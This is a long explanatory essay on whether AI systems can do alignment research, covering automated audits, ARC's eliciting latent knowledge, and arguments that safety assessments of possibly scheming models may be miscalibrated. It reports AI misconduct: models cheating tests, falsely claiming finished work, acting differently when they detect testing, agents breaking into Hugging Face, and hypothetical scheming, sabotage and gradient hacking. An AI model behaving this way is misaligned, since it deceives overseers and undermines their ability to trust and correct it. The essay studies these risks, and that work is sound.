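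Both studies came from Anthropic's programme for research fellows and share two researchers, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, so the later study extends the earlier one but does not independently replicate it.

### When a model is the judge

Benchmarks of this sort become less useful as models improve and start to pass them. Chen and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that used automated audits for scoring. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failings in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best reached an alignment score of 65 per cent with about 2,400 examples. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

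Automated auditing is closer to what companies hope to do, which is to have one model help align its successor, and it relies more on judgement than the benchmarks do. People write a short description of a failing and a marking scheme, one model invents situations that might provoke the failing, and another grades the conversation. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal gets 1, partial help gets 5 to 7, and concrete help gets 8 to 10. A person can read the conversation and check the grade. Leike calls automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one.

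One known weakness is that models sometimes notice they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. After Anthropic removed the data, the model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that this awareness has had only a minor effect on measured progress. He worries more about later models whose actions people no longer understand, because nobody could then check the grades by reading the conversations.

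Audits also find only what their designers thought to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that some failings have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failings may show up only when an agent works for several days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training for other purposes.

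### A score for research taste

The test for choosing what to study is even less clear. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to score this choice with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better, discussed their disagreements, revised their scores, and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. Even then, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 per cent of the time.

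The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time when using the most reasoning effort and 48 per cent when using the least, while guessing would give 50 per cent. With 92 pairs, a typical random error is about 5 points, so the higher result is only about two such errors above guessing and the lower one is no better than guessing.

TASTE gives a fuzzy task a definite score, but the score measures agreement with a particular group of researchers, not whether the proposals they preferred led to better research. A model could score 100 per cent by learning their preferences, including any mistaken ones. A benchmark of completed projects could check predictions against results, though somebody would still have to decide which results were valuable.

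Leike thinks poor taste may not hold automated research back much, because decisions that require taste take up only a small part of researchers' time. AI agents could also try many ideas, including ones that a person with good taste would reject, and keep those that work. This is reasonable where a score shows which ideas work, but without one, someone has to sort through the results, which also requires taste.

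### From a diamond in a vault to a conjecture

One of the problems that Chen and colleagues set aside is how to get a model to reveal what it knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has spent several years trying to define this problem precisely. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in a December 2021 report and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

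In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action with the best-looking video. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might know this, but the video would still look fine.

One could train a "reporter", an addition to the system that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?", on cases where people can check the answer. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the system knows, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and the training examples don't include those cases. The same ambiguity arises with the man who turns left towards the bakery, because two explanations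 fit everything he does until the bakery moves.

To test a proposed solution, ARC's researchers look for a plausible story in which it would produce the wrong reporter. One such story is enough to reject the proposal, just as one clear counterexample was enough to reject Meno's definitions. But people have to judge which stories are plausible, and failing to think of one doesn't prove that a proposal works. ARC held a prize contest in early 2022 and gave prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals it received, but the problem remained unsolved.

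ARC then looked for a part of the problem that mathematics could capture. If people could explain why the system normally predicts an intact diamond, they could check whether the same explanation accounts for a new prediction. If it doesn't, the camera may be showing the usual picture for an unusual reason. This check requires a precise definition of an explanation. Requiring a proof would be too strict, because nobody can prove much of interest about a large neural network.

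In 2022, Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman proposed using heuristic arguments instead. These start by assuming that quantities are unrelated, and revise the estimate whenever someone points out a connection. For example, suppose we want to estimate how many ways there are to write 1,000,000 as the sum of two primes. Near a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime, and 500,000 pairs of positive whole numbers add up to a million. If the two numbers in a pair were unrelated, about 500,000 / 13.8², or 2,600, of the pairs would consist of two primes.

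But the two numbers are always both odd or both even, and every prime except 2 is odd. There are 250,000 odd pairs, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number that could be odd or even, so the estimate rises to about 5,200. The actual number is 5,402. This argument is not a proof, and noticing another connection could change the estimate again. The 2022 paper left open whether any exact procedure could handle all such revisions sensibly.

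In 2025, Neyman published a related conjecture that is precisely stated. It concerns reversible circuits that turn one string of 3n bits into another, and whether any input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings as a random one would, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10^445.

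If a circuit nevertheless has no such input, there is presumably a reason. The conjecture is that this reason can always be stated briefly enough for a computer to check it quickly. More precisely, the conjecture is that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, accepts every circuit with no such input when given the right advice, and rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the advice.

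A proof would settle this conjecture, and mathematicians could state it in Lean, so it is the kind of problem that people can give to an AI system. A disproof would be harder to get. If every problem in the class NP had a fast algorithm (P = NP), a fast program could check each circuit directly and the conjecture would be true. Disproving it would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems.

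Even a proof would leave researchers a long way from building an honest reporter. It would show that short explanations exist for one property of one kind of circuit, but not how to find them or whether the same holds for neural networks. People would also have to decide whether a prediction with an unusual explanation was a sign of deception. ARC's researchers made the problem exact by replacing a question about the vault with one about explanations, and then with one about circuits. No checker can confirm that the final question still captures what they wanted to know about the vault.

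Later in 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal that can be scored. Researchers try to estimate a neural network's average output by analysing its parameters, at least as accurately as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. In January 2026, ARC published a collection of networks that nobody had yet fully explained, though each had fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with about 4 billion in the student model in Wen's experiments.

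## How would researchers recognise a solution to alignment?

Before a company releases a new AI system, somebody has to combine the evidence about it, from benchmark scores to theoretical arguments, and decide whether it is safe enough. Meno asked how a searcher would recognise the answer on finding it, and the same question applies to this decision. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that research by AI systems could lead people to a convincing but badly wrong answer, even if none of the systems was trying to mislead anyone.

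### Each generation helps to assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan like those that several researchers have proposed. Developers begin with a model, Agent 0, that is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). Human researchers and copies of Agent 0 then work on aligning a slightly more capable model, Agent 1, and finish by producing an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers release Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2. Each generation takes over more of the research from people, in the hope that many small steps will lead to a safe superintelligence.

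The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10 per cent of the days for which she gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, and she can check this after a few hundred forecasts. An AI company releases only a few major models and may never find out whether one of them was scheming. The assessment of Agent 1 also has to cover whether people will be able to judge Agent 1's research well enough to assess Agent 2, so a mistake about one generation can affect all later ones.

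Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the research could look sound but contain errors nobody notices, leading the developers to release a misaligned system they believe is safe. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could be scheming from the start and sabotage the research, or researchers might not find a way to align the next model, in which case the developers would know they had failed and could stop.

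In the early stages, people would still make the most important judgements, such as whether a result would hold outside the experiment and whether the experiments cover enough situations. The assessment might be quite informal, perhaps even based on a survey of the company's research staff. Later, agents would invent their own measures of alignment and write the assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. Human researchers would then be like a funding body reading reports on the projects it has paid for.

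### Why trial and error may not be enough

Researchers cannot safely release a very capable system to see whether it does harm, so they have to assess its safety through proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal workings. They then have to judge how much the results show about the new system. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

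Their evidence that people misjudge research in this way comes mainly from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. This example shows that an entire field can be wrong for decades, but not that people are systematically wrong about evidence on AI systems, which is the least well supported premise in the argument.

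Physics recovered from the aether because physicists could test their ideas and try again. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of trial and error works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test with confidence, and may not work at all for a safety assessment. If the assessment is too optimistic, a company may discover the mistake only after releasing a misaligned system. Charlie Griffin, also of the AI Security Institute, calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026).

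Research that makes AI more capable has less of this difficulty. If a bad idea ruins a training run, the developers lose time and money and start again. One reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that people can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by something as concrete as revenue, whereas they can evaluate alignment only by judgement that may be faulty.

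Others think trial and error will be enough. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* expects alignment to be much easier than feared because developers can fail many times, recover and learn from their mistakes. Events in 2026 partly support this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people found out, and investigators could read the agents' messages to one another. But a system that behaves well until it can do serious harm would give no such warning. The disagreement is largely about whether weaker systems would first fail in the same way, and visibly enough for people to learn from it.

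### Errors that reviewers do not see

Human research contains errors too, and reviewers miss many of them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch. The most important is that developers train AI systems on human approval. Suppose a model's papers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and training removes all the obvious ones because reviewers mark them down. The papers are now much better, but reviewers no longer find anything wrong with them and might conclude that they contain no errors.

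*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the example of a police investigator who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and few people could make up such a story. A superintelligent suspect could easily invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers who judge a paper by how careful it looks similarly assume that its author could not easily fake that care.

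AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the model being tested can read. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might never think to look. Models can recognise who wrote a text from very small clues, so they could also recognise a test from clues that people would not notice.

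The amount of research makes this worse, since agents can produce papers faster than people can read them, and reviewers under pressure will check each one less carefully. Agents that share the same training are also likely to share the same mistakes. Some correct solutions may depend on arguments that no person can follow. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects people to understand the work of an AI system that does research about as well as they do, because it will be in their own field. If so, this last problem would arise only once AI systems had become much better researchers than people.

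Errors also spread if agents choose how to measure success. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people invented the score, "performance gap recovered", and could see how agents exploited it. If an agent invents a measure with a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect every later study that uses the measure.

Current models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. These figures suggest that AI systems will make errors in hard research, but they include only cases that people caught, so they are little evidence of how many errors reviewers will miss.

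### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose that a safe model is certain to pass each of ten studies, that a scheming model passes each with a probability of 1/3, and that we initially think the two possibilities are equally likely. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with a probability of (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049, so ten passes make the odds 59,049 to 1 that the model is safe.

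Now suppose that all ten studies depend on the same assumption, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that it is false. If it is false, every model passes every study, whether or not it is scheming. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/59,049) ≈ 0.10002.

A safe model still always passes, so the odds that the model is safe are 1 to 0.10002, or about 10 to 1. The probability that it is scheming has risen from less than 1 in 59,000 to about 1 in 11, although the results are the same.

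| Studies passed | Odds of safety if the studies are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10^47 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

After the first few studies, more research of the same kind barely raises the odds. Only greater confidence in the assumption can raise them much above 10 to 1. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the assumption was false, ten passes would give odds of about 100 to 1. So the result depends almost entirely on how likely the assumption is to be false, which is a fuzzy judgement.

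A different kind of study would help more. Suppose five studies depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 10 per cent chance of being false. A scheming model passes each group of five with probability 0.1 + 0.9/243, or about 0.104, and both groups with probability about 0.011. The odds are now about 93 to 1, with the same number of studies as before.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. A reader could notice that shared assumption, but other connections are harder to see. Studies may share methods or human reviewers with the same biases, and the agents that produced them may share training data. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* points out that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that a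 field run by one model or a few closely related ones would lose this protection. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch results due to chance, but a model might well make the same mistake of judgement every time.

Comparing the studies in pairs is not enough either. For example, suppose the errors of three studies depend on two fair coin tosses. Study A is wrong if the first coin lands heads, study B if the second does, and study C if the coins match. Each study has a 1/2 chance of being wrong, and knowing that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that either of the others is. But if A and B are both wrong, both coins landed heads, so C is wrong too. All three are wrong 1/4 of the time, twice as often as if their errors were independent.

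Such connections can also appear suddenly. A new model might learn to influence how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. A company could simplify the problem by having an agent select a few key papers, but it would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues mention that safety engineers have proposed mapping such connections with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others. These can help with connections that people know about.

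### Research that people can check only by thinking

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they check whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting internet text. In what he calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment was useful or an interpretation fits the data. These judgements are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting them, and biologists and physicists have agreed on a great deal. In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods don't help much by the time people have to evaluate the work, so they rely on thinking and argument, as in philosophy or long-range prediction.

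Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people check it, not how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He does count much of the theoretical work on alignment, including attempts to define an agent and ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge. He doubts that people can reliably evaluate this sort of work, because philosophers still disagree about many of their oldest questions.

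An overall safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, even if every study in it is an experiment, because somebody has to combine the results into one estimate of risk. In Carlsmith's terms, the final step of the plan therefore falls in the category that people are worst at judging.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and others of about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. The commenter thinks one group made a mistaken assumption about what it was measuring. Carlsmith replies that this still counts as normal science, because people can probably test the explanation once somebody suggests it.

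The commenter's answer to this raises a more serious difficulty. If an AI system tells us that a paper is missing something important and names the gap, we can usually check, but we can't check its answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks that developers will face the same difficulty when they ask an AI system for better model designs, and will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That is true, but a company that overlooks a good design ends up with a slightly worse product, whereas a safety assessment that overlooks a flaw has failed at its only purpose.

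Carlsmith remains fairly optimistic. He thinks the goal should be an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, because its work would be easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. He is cautiously hopeful that building one will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Such a system could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. In an appendix, Carlsmith asks how much untestable conceptual research people needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers could learn from rockets that exploded, and alignment researchers may not be able to learn from failures in the same way.

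### Is it easier to judge work than to produce it?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. If so, people could leave most of the research to AI systems and spend their own time checking it. Football fans can see who is winning although few of them could play at that level, and people can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Most computer scientists also believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

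Academic research is a harder case, and Leike's evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). The real committees did better than that, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because reviewers who share a bias will also agree.

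Leike also argues that if nobody can recognise good alignment research, people are in trouble even if humans do all of it. A person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it alone. This is a strong reply to anyone who trusts human research but thinks that evaluating AI research is hopeless.

Readers of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* discussed this reply. One pointed out that a person's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but is unlikely to have been selected for looking right while being wrong. Another illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 texts of a certain length would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, but only 2^100 of them are correct. An AI system that picks one of the promising texts at random has a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a correct one, or about 1 in 10^30.

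A third participant replied that the same argument would imply that most convincing proposals by human authors are wrong. The reply seems right, because authors do not pick at random from all convincing texts. What matters is whether they are trying to be right or only to convince, and people have some evidence about this for themselves and their colleagues. Carlsmith calls this evaluating the process rather than the output, and notes that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system.

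Another exchange concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used method of encrypting data. One participant guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise good encryption, mostly by discovering ways to attack it. Nobody has yet proved the standard secure. An opponent maintained that recognising a good encryption method, or a successful attack, is still easier than inventing one.

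The two sides are partly talking about different things. Judging is easier than producing when the task is to check a flaw, such as an attack, that somebody has already found. An overall safety assessment has to confirm that there are no flaws. That is hard, and it is much less clear that judging is easier than producing in this case.

Leike doubts the strongest version of the claim, that people will be able to reject every bad proposal. Rejecting good proposals matters much less, as with proof checkers, because AI systems can always produce more. He is more optimistic about a weaker version, in which people use AI systems to help find flaws, and together they are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

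He also lists exceptions to the general principle. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether somebody else's is genuine. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike agreed with an audience member that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can verify them but only the holder of a secret key can produce them. So people can sometimes design things to be easy to check. Where they have not, bad products can do well. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label. Customers would need a laboratory to find this out.

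Two further exceptions are especially relevant to alignment. Someone may have deliberately made the work hard to check, for example by hiding a weakness in a model through the random numbers used in training. Or people may be unable to learn from the real world, as when they have to review a program without running it because it might be dangerous. Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw.

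### Training on easier tasks

If people cannot reliably judge how well a task is done, they cannot train an agent to do it well just by rewarding the answers they approve of. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train the agent on a related task that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, developers might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score, and hope that it learns what makes models honest or dishonest.

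It is hard to tell how well the agent's skill has carried over to the original task, because somebody would have to judge its performance on that task, which is what people could not do. The agent's training is also only as good as the tests. If existing honesty tests favour models that merely sound candid, the agent will learn to predict which models sound candid.

Some people expect that training AI systems on more tasks with checkable answers will eventually make them good at tasks without checkable answers too, and cite as evidence that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could train models on it directly. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that skills carry over to tasks people judge badly.

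Carlsmith suggests studying how skills carry over between levels of difficulty that people can still evaluate. If people can check physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train an AI system on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. Weak-to-strong research is based on this idea, but one of the methods that Anthropic's agents found did not carry over to programming, which is a reason for caution. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming system could behave well on level 2 so that people would trust it on level 3.

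People would need one of two things to rely on this remedy: a theory of how models generalise that was good enough to predict the outcome, or a better way to evaluate the hard tasks themselves. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about whether a skill will carry over from training to actual use, because developers can keep training a model on what it encounters in use.

### Dividing a judgement into parts

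The other remedy is scalable oversight, using AI systems to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Many versions divide a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person only has to judge the step on which the disagreement depends.

Bowkis and colleagues see two open problems. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave reveals about a much more capable one. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

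The other problem is how to combine the answers. A mathematical proof is correct if every step is correct, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, so its conclusion can be wrong even when each part is right. In the example of the ten studies, a judge could correctly conclude that each study favours safety by 2.5 to 1, then multiply the ten results to get odds of about 9,500 to 1, when the correct odds are 10 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to avoid this error.

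Carlsmith doubts that the method can overcome every lack of expertise. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating a new result in string theory. He thinks they would probably fail, even if they divided the work into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. But he thinks experts would find it much easier to evaluate research at their own level.

### Tests on questions with known answers

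The argument depends on how well people and AI systems judge hard tasks, which researchers can partly measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this with finished research that appeared after a model's training cutoff. Because the researchers know the answer and the model doesn't, they can see whether a team of agents and non-experts reaches it, and which ways of organising the team work best. They could also give agents the notes and code from a completed project and compare how the agents continue it with what people did.

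Researchers can also test scalable oversight on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. They treat the experts' verdict as the right answer and measure how much oversight improves the non-experts' judgement. Carlsmith similarly proposes that physicists from outside string theory use an AI system to reproduce string theory results that its developers had kept out of its training data. For conceptual work, he suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and testing whether AI helps people find them.

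Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents combine evidence by asking them to predict events that depend on one another. They also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for the errors with AI help. Another of their proposals is for an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain as much of its information as possible, so that people would have less to read and fewer connections between studies to consider. Researchers could score the new studies by how well a different agent predicts the original conclusions from them.

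It would be much harder to maintain that people could not recognise a sound safety assessment if non-experts with AI help nearly always agreed with the experts, reviewers found most hidden errors, and agents gave calibrated estimates when the evidence was connected. Poor results would strengthen that claim before anyone had relied on such an assessment.

These tests have limits. Finished research covers questions that people managed to settle, which may be easier to judge than open ones. People can only plant errors they can think of, and an AI system's own mistakes may be stranger. Researchers would still have to decide how far success on questions with known answers carries over to a question whose answer nobody knows.

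## How do vague questions become precise, and can AI systems do that work?

A question with a known answer makes a good test, but somebody first had to state it precisely enough to have an answer. Problem formulation turns a vague question into one with a test for whether a proposed answer is correct. Mathematicians and scientists have done this for questions that once looked about as vague as "is this AI system aligned?" If AI systems could do it too, developers could give them a vague goal and get back a precise one, but would still have to decide whether it was the right one.

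### What counts as a procedure?

The tenth problem on the list David Hilbert published in 1900 was to find a procedure that could decide, in a finite number of steps, whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For equations with one unknown this is easy. If x³ − 4x − 15 = 0, then x(x² − 4) = 15, so x must divide 15, and trying 1, 3, 5, 15 and their negatives shows that 3 is a solution. With several unknowns, there may be infinitely many candidates. In 2019, the mathematician Andrew Booker found three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 33. Each has 16 digits, so a search that stopped at 15 digits would have missed them.

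Hilbert did not define "procedure", and he would not have needed to if the answer had been yes, because mathematicians would have recognized a working procedure when they saw one. But proving that no procedure exists requires a definition, because the proof must cover every possible procedure, including those that nobody has thought of.

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Turing each published a definition of what a procedure can compute. Church proposed that the computable functions are those that can be defined in the lambda calculus, a notation he had invented. The logician Kurt Gödel had heard a version of this proposal two years earlier and found it unsatisfactory. Turing started from what a person does when calculating on paper. The person can use only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look almost identical. The person also sees only a few symbols at a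 time and has a limited number of states of mind. A Turing machine can imitate each step of such a calculation, so it can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following rules. This argument convinced Gödel. Turing also proved that his machines and the lambda calculus compute exactly the same functions.

Nobody can prove that Turing's definition is correct, because the idea it replaces was never exact. Mathematicians accept the definition because his analysis is persuasive, every known procedure fits the definition, and people who started from very different ideas kept arriving at provably equivalent definitions. So people recognised the answer to a "what is it?" question of the kind Socrates asked, although they had no test for it in advance.

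Hilbert's tenth problem was now precise, but it took until 1970 to settle. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson did much of the work, and Yuri Matiyasevich supplied the last step. They showed that if a program can list a set of numbers, there is a polynomial equation containing n that has a whole-number solution exactly when n is in the set. If we number all computer programs, a program can list the numbers of those that stop by running them all in rotation and writing down each number as that program finishes. So some such equation has a solution exactly when program n stops. A procedure of the kind Hilbert wanted would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

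Turing's definition of a procedure was a favourable case, because people already agreed on nearly all the examples. Everyone accepted long division as a procedure, and nobody thought that "guess the answer" was one. Turing had to find a definition that fitted those judgements, but he did not have to change them.

### Polyhedra with holes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a messier case in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue in which a teacher and students discuss solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, V − E + F always seems to equal 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

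The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. For a cube, it works as follows:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat, like a sheet of rubber. This leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, so we need to show that the flat figure always gives 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1 (8 − 17 + 10).
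3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Sometimes an edge and a face disappear, and sometimes two edges, a corner and a face do. Neither changes the total.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Then the students produce counterexamples. A picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has two separate surfaces, with 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces in total, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

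One student refuses to accept such objects as polyhedra and changes the definition to exclude them, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. This rescues the formula, but we learn nothing from it. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails. When we remove a face from the picture frame, the rest will not stretch out flat, because the hole is still there. The theorem therefore holds for solids that do stretch flat, and we have learned from the proof which property matters.

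Even the word "face" needs a definition. Without the mitre lines, the front of the frame is a single ring, and so is the back, so the frame has 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Counting rings as faces therefore makes the formula hold for the frame, but not for a cube with a smaller cube glued to the middle of its top, where 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Later mathematicians ruled out ring-shaped faces and counted the holes in the solid. For a surface in one piece with h holes, V − E + F = 2 − 2h, so the 0 for the frame with mitre lines follows from a more general theorem.

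Researchers who define alignment can respond to a counterexample by narrowing a definition or by correcting their argument. Suppose a laboratory claims that a model that never states a falsehood will not mislead its users, and then somebody finds a model that says "I ran the tests" when it ran two of the ten. The laboratory could reply that omissions do not count as misleading, which would keep its claim true by definition. Or it could notice that its argument assumed only false statements mislead people, drop that assumption, and test for omissions as well. The second response is better only because users care about being misled in either way. Whether a new definition is an improvement depends on what people want the concept for, and this was easier to settle in geometry.

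### Problems as sets of constraints

The philosopher Thomas Nickles, in *What Is a Problem That We May Solve It?* (1981), defines a problem as the constraints on its solution plus the demand to find it. The constraints describe the solution before anyone has it, which is also Simon's answer to Meno. Nickles adds that a problem can begin with few constraints and gain more as research proceeds, so a vague problem can be an early stage of a precise one.

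The physics of heat radiation is a good example. In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff showed that the light inside a closed, evenly heated box depends only on the temperature, not on what the box is made of. He asked for the formula that gives its intensity at every frequency. Ludwig Boltzmann then derived a rule for the total intensity, which rises 16-fold when the absolute temperature doubles. In 1893, Wilhelm Wien showed that the intensity curve for one temperature determines the curves for all the others. By 1900, the theoretical constraints and accurate measurements had narrowed the possibilities so much that Max Planck found the formula largely by fitting a curve.

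Planck could explain the formula only by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light in fixed amounts. Until then, physicists had assumed that energy could take any value. So research can also remove a constraint that everyone had taken for granted.

On this view, alignment already has some constraints. A solution must not produce a system that kills its users or resists shutdown, and it must be useful enough for developers to adopt. ARC's counterexamples to proposals for eliciting latent knowledge have added others. The growing list is progress, but unlike the constraints in the radiation problem, it might leave many incompatible solutions or none. Constraints are more likely to conflict when they come from different people, as they do with human values.

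### Becoming less confused

Some alignment researchers have made this kind of progress their main aim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first organisations to work on alignment, called it "deconfusion". Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, explained the term in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

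His example is infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor's late nineteenth-century definitions resolve the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members. Adding eight members to an endless list does not change its size, because we can move every old member down eight places. But subtracting infinity from infinity has no fixed result. Taking the even numbers away from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, while taking away all the numbers above 8 leaves only eight. A student today can learn this in an afternoon without being as clever as Cantor.

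Soares points out that people can be mostly right for years before they can say exactly what they know. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations that anyone with the training could use. Soares believed alignment was still at Faraday's stage or earlier. When he tried to explain what he meant by "optimisation" or "aiming" a system, he had to be careful not to talk nonsense.

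One of Soares's examples is programs that play board games, which seem to pose no risk of taking over the world because they reason only about a board. A more general system would reason about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. Reasoning about the real world cannot require an accurate model of the universe, because people did it for thousands of years before they had any physics. Soares suspected that his questions about this were confused, and concluded that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

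There is no agreed way to measure deconfusion. Soares admitted that people had to judge MIRI's results mostly by abstract argument, with little support from practical demonstrations, and that most outsiders would probably see no practical value in the work. MIRI's supporters have also given different accounts of how the work was meant to make AI systems safer. At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders decided that the research directions announced in 2018 had largely failed. This suggests that sustained effort by people who care about precision is not enough to make alignment precise, though it does not show that the task is impossible.

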